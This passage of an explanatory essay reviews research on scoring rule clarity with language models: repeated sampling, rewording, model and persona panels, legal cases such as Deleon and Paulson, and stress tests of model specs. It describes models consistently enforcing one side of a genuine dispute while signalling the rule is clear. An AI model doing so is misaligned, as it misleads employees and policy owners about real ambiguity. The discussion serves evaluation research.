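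The remaining option is to ask the model how confident it is. The model generates this number like any other text, and the number depends on the question. "How sure are you that the rule forbids this?" is about the model's own confidence, while "How many of 100 colleagues would agree?" is about expected agreement. Choi combines stated confidence with token probabilities by asking for a number from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes") and averaging the numbers the model is most likely to write, weighted by their probabilities. If "100" has a probability of 0.7 and "50" has 0.3, the score is 85. Checking calibration, such as whether answers with a score of 85 are right 85% of the time, requires a set of cases with known answers.

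### Changing the words of the question

Repeated sampling and token probabilities both test a single wording of a question, but employees will word the same question differently. One will ask whether she may accept the concert tickets, and another whether the policy prohibits them. If the system's answers to these two questions conflict, repeating only one of them won't reveal the problem.

Normalized conflict splits into the same two parts here, with wordings in place of interpreters. The doubt within wordings is sampling noise, the variation that remains when the wording stays the same. The difference between wordings is sensitivity to wording. Suppose a developer tries four wordings of Case B, and the probability of "forbidden" is 0.9 under the first two and 0.1 under the other two. Normalized conflict is then 1, of which 0.36 is sampling noise and 0.64 is sensitivity to wording. A developer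 who tried only the first wording would have seen the model answer "forbidden" about 90% of the time.

The effect of changing a prompt is easy to confuse with the model's randomness. *Judge AI* (2026), a study that ran OpenAI's GPT models through an experiment designed for human judges, tried several prompts and got somewhat different results. It acknowledges that either the changes in content or the model's randomness might have caused the differences. To separate the two, a developer can repeat each wording several times and measure how well the model agrees with itself before comparing wordings. With ten samples per wording, a model that answers at random will appear to have a sensitivity to wording of about 0.10, when the true value is zero. The developer can calculate this excess and subtract it.

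Rewording must also preserve the question's meaning. Changing "May she accept the tickets?" to "May she accept a ticket?" leaves out the fact that creates the doubt in Case B, so a model that answers the two differently may be reading carefully. This mistake is a particular risk when another model writes the variants, as is common, because thousands of them might never be checked by hand.

### When more than one reading is defensible

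The variation that remains in a model's answers after removing sampling noise and sensitivity to wording does not necessarily come from real ambiguity in the rule. A model might answer "forbidden" half the time under every wording because competent interpreters are evenly divided, or because it is guessing at something they all know, and its answers would look the same in both cases.

| Model's answers | Competent interpreters | Score suggests | Actual position |
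|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | Evenly split | Unclear rule | The rule is ambiguous |
| Evenly split | All agree | Unclear rule | The model is guessing |
| All the same | All agree on that answer | Clear rule | The rule is clear |
| All the same | Evenly split | Clear rule | The model always picks one side |

Entropy, normalized conflict and the share of the most common answer depend only on the first column, so they can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. Any formula that does so must use information about the interpreters as well as the model's answers.

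This matters less for the questions researchers usually use to develop these measures, such as the capital of a country. Those questions have one right answer, so informed people don't divide evenly and the first and last rows don't apply. A wide spread then suggests that the model doesn't know the answer, and consistency is reasonable evidence that it does. These inferences aren't justified when a question has several valid answers. Confusing the first two rows is fairly harmless for a company, since the system only refers a question it could have answered. The last row is dangerous because the system enforces one side of a real dispute and reports that the rule is clear.

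Some evidence suggests that models tend toward the last row. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 difficult questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers broadly followed people's but were more uniform. On a question about immigrant detention, a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time, though most differences were more moderate. If models vary less than people even where their typical answers are similar, a score based on the models' spread will tend to overstate how clear rules are.

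### Ten queries per model in *Deleon*

In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit tried to gauge a model's reliability by repeating a question. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and a federal sentencing guideline increases the offense level by two if the robber "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom asked Claude for the ordinary meaning of that phrase, asked again, and was unsettled to get a slightly different answer. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the question ten times each, opening a new chat every time.

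The thirty answers varied in length and examples, but all described some tangible force, whether a person's hands or an object such as handcuffs. Newsom had reasoned beforehand that wildly different answers would suggest a lack of confidence, while answers with a common core would make it more likely that the model was right. In effect, he estimated semantic entropy by eye and got zero. He called the experiment "not perfectly scientific", and we can say how much ten matching answers prove.

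Suppose a model gives some other answer at a rate *p*. The chance that *k* independent samples all avoid it is (1 − *p*) to the power *k*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced a different answer at least 95% of the time. Solving for *p* gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Identical answers | Upper limit on the rate of other answers |
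|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Ten matching answers from Claude don't rule out that it would define the phrase differently a quarter of the time, since a model with that rate would still give ten matches in about one attempt in eighteen. Taking all thirty answers together, the average rate of differing definitions across the three models could be as high as 9.5%. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 1% for one model would take 299 identical answers.

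The formula applies only to the answers that this model would give to this prompt at this temperature. A larger sample, even one of 299 answers, measures the rate of those answers more precisely but doesn't show whether other interpreters would agree. In Case C, a model that takes "supplier" in its everyday sense could answer 299 times that the rule does not cover a bidder's dinner. This would be strong evidence that the model would hardly ever answer differently, but the answer would still be wrong about what the policy owner has decided.

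In *Deleon*, Judge Robin Rosenbaum counted how federal appeals courts had interpreted the phrase, which revealed a disagreement that sampling the models could not. At least five courts required more than pointing a gun and giving orders. Four others and the Eleventh Circuit did not, and the Third Circuit weighed five factors. A reading that divides appeals courts almost evenly is far from acte clair, yet all three models had given the same answer.

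The models' definition also conflicted with the law that applied. Newsom and Rosenbaum both thought that the plain text required physical contact or something like it, and that their court's precedents were mistaken. But those precedents bound them, and the court upheld the longer sentence. This is an example of Case C, where the authoritative interpreter has already rejected the ordinary meaning.

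Newsom also asked for a definition, not for a judgment on whether this cashier had been physically restrained. He noted that other researchers had asked models to apply the words to the facts. The choice matters for a clarity score because interpreters can agree on a definition and still disagree about a case. For example, ten identical definitions of "gift" would not settle whether the concert tickets are one.

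He also argued that the small variations were reassuring, because if someone could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase meant, their answers would also differ at the margins and share a common core. The two kinds of variation can look alike, but people's answers vary because the speakers have different experience, while a model's vary because each is a random draw from the same set of probabilities. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, call this kind of problem an "epistemic gap", meaning that the method may not measure what its users say it measures.

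Asking more times does not close that gap. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes experiments, inspired by Newsom's opinions, in which the researcher Chen put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. She concluded that the models do not interpret texts as people do. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues used far fewer queries. They took the questions from Newsom's two opinions on the subject and got the opposite judgments by subtly changing the wording. Because they were looking for such wordings, their test shows that a motivated party could find them, but not how often an ordinary user would run into one.

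### Insurance claims in nine wordings

Purushothama and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording more systematically. They used the 138 insurance claims that Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues wrote for a 2023 study of how people estimate agreement. That study collected about 30 human judgments on each claim. Purushothama and colleagues gave each claim to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings asked whether the policyholder was covered, with the answers ordered "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage, or which of two options was correct.

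Testing 15 models on 138 claims gave 2,070 pairs of a model and a claim. In only nine pairs did the model give the same judgment under all nine wordings. Five of these came from GPT-4, three from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and one from Ministral. Llama's three mean little, because that model answered "not covered" to all 138 claims when asked the plain yes/no question. Two other models answered "covered" every time. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks. If clarity were measured by repeated sampling, a model that always gave the same answer would produce a perfect score even for an unclear rule.

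The figure of nine in 2,070 understates how consistent the better models were. One of the wordings asked, in effect, "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", which is hard for people too, and a single slip was enough to break unanimity. GPT-4 gave the same judgment under at least eight wordings for 68 of the 138 claims and under at least seven for 125. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the judgments were unanimous in only a third of cases. Nobody tested people on all nine wordings, so it is unclear how much more consistent a careful human reader would have been.

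How the researchers extracted the answers could also matter. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested models on more general tasks and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring, in particular from methods that compare token probabilities or demand an exact form of words. The variation fell substantially when another model judged the answers by their meaning instead. Purushothama and colleagues did rely on token probabilities, but they also compared these with answers they extracted by hand and found the probabilities more robust for their purpose. With only two possible judgments, a scorer is less likely to miss a correct answer in unfamiliar words. The objection probably weakens their result somewhat, but it's hard to see how it could explain why a model changes its answer when "yes or no" becomes "do you agree".

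A second test compared the models with people. For each claim, the researchers subtracted the probability of "not covered" from the probability of "covered" and checked how well this difference predicted the share of people who thought the claim was covered. GPT-4 did best, with an R-squared of 0.60 on the plain yes/no question, meaning its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in people's judgments. Only one other model, the largest instruction-tuned Llama, scored above 0.5.

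GPT-4's probabilities could also predict the majority answer for 83% of the claims, but only after the researchers had used the human answers to choose the best cutoff. Always guessing "covered" would have been right for 61%. One of its worst errors concerned Belinda, a sculptor who fills her bathtub with paint. The tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source", and only 17% of people thought she was covered. GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 0.85 higher than "not covered", so a system that referred only doubtful cases would not have referred this one.

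Eric Martínez views such numbers more favorably. In a 2025 study described by Purushothama and colleagues, he tested GPT-4 on questions of ordinary meaning from real American cases. It agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of them, which Martínez argues is at least as good as the courts' own record. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. An AI deciding whether to refer a question mainly needs that sign, so a model that erred on a fifth of cases could still be very useful if its clarity score were low on those cases.

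Choi's manuscript suggests that a model's answer may change when the question is reworded. He took five contract disputes from an earlier article by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 variants of each. According to Scher, GPT-4o sometimes expressed complete confidence in one answer and, after a slight change of wording, equal confidence in the opposite one. Purushothama and colleagues note that some of the variants changed the question more than slightly, which would explain part of the variation in the answers. A wide spread of scores is less serious than a reversal, because a model whose confidence that a rule forbids a gift varies between 60 and 95 still gives the employee the same answer every time.

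Choi also asked eight models and 1,007 people the same questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.051 among the models and 0.285 among the people. Even the people agreed little, which suggests that many of the questions were hard. The models therefore had good reason to express doubt rather than complete confidence in either answer.

### Eight cases from the Ninth Circuit

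The insurance study compared models with laypeople, whereas Scher compared a model with judges. He chose eight decisions from 2023 to 2025 in which the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had said explicitly whether a text was ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 100 versions of the question for each case, and GPT-4 Turbo answered them on Choi's scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). Scher took scores near 0 or 100 to mean the text was clear to the model.

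| Case and question | Court | Average score | Model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buero*: is waiting for a security check "authorized attendance"? | Ambiguous | 66.07 | Ambiguous | Yes |
| *Gonzales*: does "function or duty" cover only duties that an official cannot delegate? | Clear, judges divided | Almost 100 | Clear | Yes |
| *Leuthauser*: are airport screeners "law enforcement officers"? | Clear | 31.71 | Ambiguous | No |
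| *M&T Farms*: is selling the partners' crops "farming activity"? | Ambiguous | 98.47 | Clear | No |
| *Toledo*: does "charged with" include an accusation without formal charges? | Clear | 43.12 | Ambiguous | No |
| *Paulson*: does a phrase about timing apply to both verbs before it? | Clear, judges divided | Overwhelmingly "yes" | Clear | Yes |
| *Scheu*: is dragging a victim into a cornfield abduction? | Clear | 99.46 | Clear | Yes |
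| *Trumbull*: can a Glock 17 take a "large capacity magazine"? | Ambiguous, judges divided | 100 | Clear | No |

The model matched the court's majority in four of eight cases. (One sentence in Scher's article gives five, but his table shows four.) Coin tosses would also match half on average, though eight cases are too few to estimate the model's true rate precisely.

*Paulson* is one of the four matches, and it is the most worrying result. A tax statute makes people personally liable for unpaid estate tax if they receive, "or [have] on the date of the decedent's death", property from the estate. The court's majority found the text clear and held that the date applies only to "have", so someone who receives the property years later is also liable. GPT-4 Turbo answered, almost regardless of the wording of the question, that the date applies to both verbs, which would mean that person is not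 liable. Because the model's answers were so consistent, a system that relied on the score would have given the wrong answer without referring the question to anyone. One judge dissented and thought the text ambiguous.

The matches in the table measure agreement with the majority, but for acte clair it is more revealing to count the cases in which at least one judge found the text ambiguous. In those five cases (*Buero*, *Gonzales*, *M&T Farms*, *Paulson* and *Trumbull*), the score was middling, which signals doubt, only once. It was also middling in two of the three cases in which no judge found ambiguity. In this small sample, at least one judge found ambiguity more often when the score was confident than when it was middling.

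The middling averages were misleading. In *Buero*, the model's scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, so the average of 66 combined confident answers in both directions with some doubtful ones. Most of the variation was between wordings. Scher concludes that the model reached the right classification for an unreliable reason, which seems fair. His explanations of individual errors are more speculative. For example, he suggests that in *Leuthauser* the model read a list of three police powers as if an officer needed all of them, but a score from 0 to 100 can't show how the model arrived at it.

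Some of the mismatches may also be due more to the prompts than to the model. In *Toledo*, the court compared other provisions and similar treaties, but the sample prompt Scher prints is about "charged with" in "an extradition treaty" and doesn't include the treaty's text, so doubt was a sensible response. In *Trumbull*, the model had to say whether a particular gun qualified. That is easier than saying whether "large" has a settled meaning, because an expression that is vague in general can be clear in a particular case, as with the $900 watch.

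### Steadier answers and hidden contract terms

Most of these results concern models that were already old in 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo date from 2023, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 from 2024. Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly models with little training beyond the initial stage, because judges had argued that the amount of text in that stage made models good guides to ordinary meaning. Their findings are strong evidence against that argument but weaker evidence about the models a company would use today.

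Purushothama and colleagues summarize a 2026 follow-up by Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Nathan Schneider, which tested GPT-5 on similar insurance claims with a new set of human judgments. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, changes of wording affected it relatively little, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Reasoning does not guarantee stability in every task. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme found that commercial reasoning models gave inconsistent answers to an identical prompt asking which party should win a legal case. But if the trend in the insurance claims continues, sensitivity to wording will become a less useful warning. Unstable answers give a system some reason to refer a question, and it would have no such reason if a model consistently gave answers that differed from those of human readers.

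Consistency is less of a concern when the consistent answers are right, and in one recent experiment they usually were. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. They scored each prediction as right or wrong against the original term. Laypeople recovered about half of the hidden terms, experienced lawyers 59% and language models 88%. Different models with different prompts kept giving the same answers.

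But when the parties had chosen an unusual term, the models were right only about 60% of the time, though this was still better than every group of people. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and one-third from the particular contract's language. General expectations fail in Case C, where the company doesn't use "supplier" in its ordinary sense. If the models were as consistent about unusual terms as about common ones, a clarity score based on consistency would have missed most of those errors.

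The same design would work for a gift policy. A company could hide the policy owner's past decisions from the system, ask it about each case many times in several wordings, and count how often a consistent answer contradicted the decision. The company would learn more about the risk in Case C from testing a dozen old rulings about bidders, family members and split gifts than from another 299 samples.

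## Comparing different models and simulated interpreters

A model that always takes "supplier" in its everyday sense will give the same answer about the bidder's dinner in Case C, however often a system repeats the question. Detecting the ambiguity requires an interpreter who might read the rule differently. Few companies could ask a panel of employees about every gift, so researchers use language models in place of the other readers and score the rule's clarity by how much their answers vary.

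A developer can put the case to several separately trained models, for example one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, or to one model many times with different instructions. The instructions may tell the model to follow an interpretive method, such as keeping to the ordinary meaning of the words, or give it a *persona*, a short description of the person it should answer as.

Separately trained models differ because their makers used different data and training methods, and nobody chose those differences to represent the people who read a gift policy. A developer who prompts one model to play several interpreters can choose which views the panel includes, but its "auditor" is only that model's idea of an auditor. The members of either panel may also share errors and so agree on a wrong reading.

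### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) tests both kinds of panel on the same rules. It studies the written principles, often called a constitution, that developers use to train AI models. During this training, a model judges whether answers comply with a principle, so an unclear principle can teach inconsistent behavior.

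They define an interpreter as someone who applies an interpretive strategy to a rule. They call the interpreter reasonable if the strategy relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical justification, and leads to a judgment through coherent reasoning. A reasonable interpreter can still be wrong about what the rulemaker meant.

The clarity score is the entropy of the interpreters' verdicts on whether an answer complies with the rule. With five interpreters and a yes/no question, it can take only three values: 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two. The models also stated their confidence from 0 to 100, but the score doesn't use it. The definition requires coherent reasoning, but the models were prompted not to explain their verdicts, so nobody could check whether their reasoning was coherent.

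The panel consisted of Meta's Llama 3.3, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two Gemma models from Google. All five are openly available and were released in 2024 or 2025. The rules were 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The models judged answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most about Rule 3, which requires an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and protection against discrimination. They disagreed in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. Together, these figures imply that the panel split three to two in about half of the conversations.

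Some of this disagreement probably comes from how He and colleagues adapted the rules. Anthropic wrote its principles for choosing the better of two answers, in the form "choose the response that most supports" some value. The researchers turned them into absolute requirements on a single answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a user a bread recipe. Two recipes are easy to compare, since usually neither is less discriminatory than the other, but it is unclear whether a single recipe "clearly recognizes" a right to equality. One model may say no because the recipe doesn't mention equality, and another may say yes because nothing in it violates the principle. The models could answer only yes or no, so they couldn't say that the rule was irrelevant.

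A company would have the same problem if it asked a panel whether an employee's request to work from home "complies with the gift policy". The members might disagree even though none of them doubts what the policy means. Offering a third answer, "the rule does not apply", would prevent this.

### Prescribing a method

He et al. compared the five models' default verdicts with those each model gave when told to read a rule narrowly, by the plain meaning of its words, or broadly, by its purpose. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, all five models' default verdicts usually matched the broad reading, though for some rules most of them matched the narrow one.

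The researchers then gave all five models the same method, chosen from 12. These were the narrow and broad readings and ten traditional canons of interpretation, which are rules of thumb that American judges use to read statutes. They tested the methods on 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had divided the models most.

| What an answer must do | Entropy with no method | Lowest entropy with a method | Highest entropy with a method |
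|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Be cautious and conservative | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most methods reduced disagreement, but none was best for every rule. Treating a list as complete, so that anything not listed is excluded, helped most with the equality rule and least with the assumptions rule. Even the best result in the table, 0.40, would mean that one panel member disagreed with the rest in 55% of conversations, if the panel never split three to two.

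A lower average can also hide new disagreements. He and colleagues therefore calculated how far each method lowered entropy where the models had disagreed, and subtracted how far it raised entropy where they had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all 12 methods lowered the average, but only one scored above zero on this measure. Both results are possible because the models had agreed in only 14% of the conversations. If a method lowers entropy by 0.15 in the other 86% and raises it by 0.30 in the 14%, the average still falls by about 0.09. A company that adopted such a method would have made the rule less clear in many of the few conversations where the models had agreed.

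He and colleagues argue that restricting the set of acceptable methods can't increase entropy, because fewer readings remain possible. This is true if only one method remains and everyone applies it identically, but not in general. Suppose nine of 12 methods forbid a gift and three allow it, for an entropy of 0.81. If the policy owner removes six of the nine that forbid it, the remaining six methods split evenly and entropy rises to 1. In the researchers' own results, where they built up a panel one method at a time, adding a method to a panel of four or more often lowered the entropy, so the smaller panel was more divided.

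Whether a prescribed method makes a rule clearer depends on who prescribes it. *CILFIT* requires national courts to consider a provision's context and objectives when they read EU law, and every court bound by EU law has to follow that instruction. If the head of compliance announces that employees should read the gift policy according to its purpose, that instruction becomes part of the policy, and a panel that follows it models the policy's readers better than one that doesn't.

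A developer who picks a method because it produces low scores only hides the ambiguity. In Case C, a panel told to read narrowly would probably agree that a bidder is not a supplier and allow the dinner. The same panel, told to read for purpose, might well agree to forbid it. Entropy would be zero both times, and the developer would have decided the case by choosing the prompt. This risk is realistic because the narrow and broad instructions each reversed many verdicts in all five models. A system can guard against it by running the panel under every method the policy owner would accept and referring the question if the answers conflict.

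### Rules that divide one panel but not the other

For their other panel, He and colleagues had a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each of the 12 methods. None of this panel's five most disputed rules was among the five that most divided the separately trained models. The equality rule, on which those models almost never agreed, was the most stable of all 56 rules across methods. The rules on opposing torture and respecting freedom of thought ranked third and fourth for disagreement across methods but were among the least disputed across models.

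The paper lists the roughly 20 most disputed rules for each panel, and eight rules appear on both lists. Two lists of that length drawn at random from 56 rules would share about seven. A rule that divides one of these panels is therefore hardly more likely than other rules to divide the other panel.

A plausible explanation for the equality rule is that Qwen2.5-32B judges answers that never mention equality the same way whatever its instructions. Other models consistently judge them differently. Varying the method on a single model would miss differences between models, and comparing models that all lean toward broad readings wouldn't show how much the verdicts depend on the method. A company could run all 12 methods on each of five models, using 60 queries per case, and check whether the verdicts vary mainly by model or by method. It may not need all 12, because three or four methods accounted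 for most of the disagreement in the single-model panel.

### Rewriting a rule until the panel agrees

He and colleagues also tried to reduce disagreement by rewording the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and Qwen2.5-32B judged a set of conversations under each one, using all 12 methods. In one version, they showed the small model some of the conversations that had caused disagreement, asked it for ten rewrites, kept the one with the lowest entropy and repeated the process. In another, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward based on agreement among the 12 methods and 20% on closeness to the original text.

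For the five rules that had most divided the single-model panel, average entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10. The lower figures are for the best rewrites that most human reviewers thought had kept the original meaning.

One of these rewrites shows how entropy can fall so far. The original rule required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new one forbids answers that "promote or condone" them. A bread recipe plainly satisfies the new rule, but nobody could be sure whether it satisfied the old one. The rewrite removed this doubt by allowing answers that don't mention these subjects at all, which is a policy choice. Seven people rated how well the rewrite preserved the original meaning, from −1 (significant change) to 1 (little change), and their average rating was 0.43.

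Without the reward for staying close to the text, searching for wording that interpreters agree on could badly distort a rule. The procedure that relied on prompting turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but six of the seven reviewers said the rule's meaning had changed, and the seventh was unsure.

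Two opposite rewrites would settle Case B. The gift rule could say that gifts offered together count as one, including those for family members, or it could say that the $100 limit applies to each item separately. Either would bring the entropy of the concert tickets case close to zero, so the company can't use the score to choose between them. He and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent, and they recommend human review at the end. A system could draft both versions and ask the head of compliance which one is intended.

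They tested the new wordings only on Qwen2.5-32B, the model that helped select them. Since the two panels disagreed about which rules were unclear, the new wordings might work much less well with other models or with employees.

### Models that work from the same document

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, is much longer than a gift policy, and some of its principles can conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement among models to look for weak points in the spec. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.

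Twelve models from four companies answered these requests. For each of the two values, another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the standard deviation of the scores measured disagreement. Out of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial differences across most of the models.

That number is little help in judging whether any particular rule is clear, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult and models from different companies follow different documents. The researchers also measured what the models did rather than how they interpreted a rule, and a model might understand a principle perfectly but fail to follow it.

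The more useful test involved five OpenAI models, all subject to the same spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five) decided by majority whether each answer complied. On the requests where the five models differed most, the judges found all five answers noncompliant 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the models differed least. Zhang and colleagues point out that varied answers should be more likely to include one that complies. If none does, the spec's requirements may conflict. But about nine in ten of the requests with the most disagreement still had at least one acceptable answer, so disagreement is better evidence that a rule needs checking than that it is defective.

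Disagreement among the judges is closer to what a clarity score should capture, because all three read the same spec and the same answer. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the spec's principles.

How a system combines its judges' verdicts can matter as much as the verdicts themselves. When Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as faulty if any judge objected, rather than only if a majority did, the rate at which all five models failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. Acte clair requires a matter to be equally obvious to the other courts, not just to most of them, which points toward the stricter count. But under that count, one judge's mistaken objection can force a referral.

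Two models may disagree partly because each is inconsistent with itself. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured disagreement both between models and within a single model. They took principles that models had inferred from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and asked six models which answer in a pair each principle favored. When two models both thought a principle applied, they favored the same answer about 73% of the time. A single model asked again repeated its earlier choice about 81% of the time.

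If the two figures are comparable, uncertainty within each model accounts for about 19 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement, and differences between models account for only about eight. Clifford and colleagues describe the share that reflects real differences in interpretation as substantial, but by this estimate it is the smaller part. A developer who asked each of several models only once would mistake much of the uncertainty within models for differences between them.

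The paper also contains an unrelated figure of 73%, easily confused with the first, from a comparison of two ways to apply a whole list of principles. In one, a model read the list and chose an answer. In the other, a model voted on each principle separately and the majority decided. The two methods chose the same answer 73% of the time, and 78% after the researchers improved the principles. A list does not specify which principle should win when two conflict, so whoever applies it has to decide.

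The same thing could happen in a company whose rules are all clear when read alone. Suppose the code of conduct also tells employees to accept ordinary business hospitality. A panel might agree that a $300 dinner from a supplier exceeds the gift limit and is ordinary hospitality, but still disagree about whether the employee may go. Scoring the clarity of each rule separately would miss this, so a system should score how clearly all the relevant rules together answer the employee's question.

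### Simulated stakeholders

Dong and colleagues used language models to generate both the cases and the panel of personas that judges them. Their DELTA score averages normalized conflict over many cases.

OpenAI's GPT-5 generates cases from two versions of a policy by describing situations that comply with one and violate the other. This directs the model to details where the wording matters. GPT-5 also writes the personas in pairs with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and adds several sentences about each one's concerns. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers separate queries on behalf of each persona about whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. A typical run uses 30 personas and 40 to 60 cases.

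Asking both questions exposes cases that the policy doesn't address, but DELTA can give these cases the highest possible conflict score even when every persona agrees. If a persona answers that the gift policy neither permits nor prohibits working from home, the formula records a probability of 0.5. If every persona gives that answer, normalized conflict is 1, the maximum. A company would need to separate such cases before using the score to decide what to refer.

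To compare the personas with people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies. Some were precise, such as a ban modeled on the legal test for incitement, and others were closer to slogans, such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth." They applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged every policy.

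The rank correlation between the personas' disagreement and people's was 0.48, where 1 would mean that both ranked the policies in the same order. A correlation of this size typically means that the personas ordered about two-thirds of pairs of policies the same way people did. Counting abstract words and asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was both gave much worse results. But with only 20 policies, the true correlation for the personas could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to above 0.75.

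The figure is also for whole policies, whereas an AI applying a gift rule has to judge one request at a time. Averaging over 20 cases removes a lot of noise, so scores for individual cases are probably less reliable. For the gift rule, the average would combine the perfectly clear $900 watch with the doubtful concert tickets, so it wouldn't show how clear the rule is in either case.

Dong and colleagues then constructed a set of 20 policies, modeled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, to separate how vague a text sounds from how much people disagree when applying it. For example, "Employees may not accept lavish gifts" sounds vague, but everyone would agree on how it applies to a $900 watch and a cheap pen. Readers may disagree about how the $100 rule applies to the two concert tickets and the bidder's dinner, which would make it the more ambiguous rule in these cases even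 though it sounds more precise.

DELTA ranked the ten policies meant to produce agreement as the ten least ambiguous. When models rated ambiguity directly from the text, they put the policies in nearly the reverse order, even when prompted to imagine how different people would apply each policy. This is a good reason not to score a rule's clarity by asking a model how clear it is. It is weaker evidence for DELTA, because the researchers had written the personas to agree about one set of policies and disagree about the other. They note that someone could construct a set on which DELTA fails.

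### Whether personas disagree as people do

The correlation of 0.48 is evidence that personas can partly reproduce the pattern of human disagreement across policies. It does not show whether personas disagree as much as humans do, because a panel that disagreed half as much about every policy could produce the same ranking.

Models seem to produce too little variety by default. Dong and colleagues found that a model told only to adopt an identity gave a narrow range of answers, so they added the extra sentences about each persona's concerns. They also turned off the model's reasoning, partly to save money and partly because reasoning tends to reduce the spread of answers. These are sensible ways to increase variety, but they make the level of disagreement depend on the designers' settings. The researchers therefore treat the scores as relative, suitable only for comparing policies judged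 by the same panel on the same cases. A court deciding whether a matter is acte clair can't use a relative score to determine whether a single provision is clear enough.

Personas can also create artificial disagreement. In a run on whether the UK should try to reduce its prison population, GPT-5 produced a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan. It gave her a stolen car, a $500 insurance deductible, and a demand that any savings from releasing prisoners appear on her property tax bill. Her views on the British policy would come from these made-up details, not from the policy's wording.

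The instructions make this more likely. The human participants in the speech study had to apply each policy as written and set aside their own opinions, while the personas had to answer after thinking "from their own point of view". The tasks therefore differed somewhat, which may be one reason the correlation wasn't higher.

Suppose that in Case B, half of a company's personas are purchasing staff who enjoy suppliers' hospitality and half are auditors who distrust it. The purchasing staff say each ticket is under the limit, and the auditors say the two count together. Normalized conflict is 1, and the system rightly refers the question. But the personas may have answered according to what they want, in which case they would have disagreed even if the text had been clear.

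The developer can test whether the disagreement comes from the text or from a preference by adding a sentence that settles the question: "Gifts offered together count as one gift, including gifts to an employee's family." The tickets now clearly count as one $120 gift, which is over the limit. If the purchasing staff change their answer, the earlier disagreement came from the text. If they still say the rule allows the tickets, they are expressing a preference. Adding the opposite sentence, that the limit applies to each item separately, tests the auditors in the same way.

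Telling the personas to act as referees might also help. So might asking them how ordinary employees would read the rule, since that kind of question reduced the influence of policy preferences on law students. It is unclear whether either instruction works as well on simulated people as on real ones.

Self-interested personas are still useful because they may find readings that a neutral interpreter would overlook. An employee who wants the tickets, for example, will look hard for a reading that allows them. The system should assess her reading as an argument rather than count it as a vote, since another possible reading does not by itself defeat acte clair.

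### Predicting real disputes

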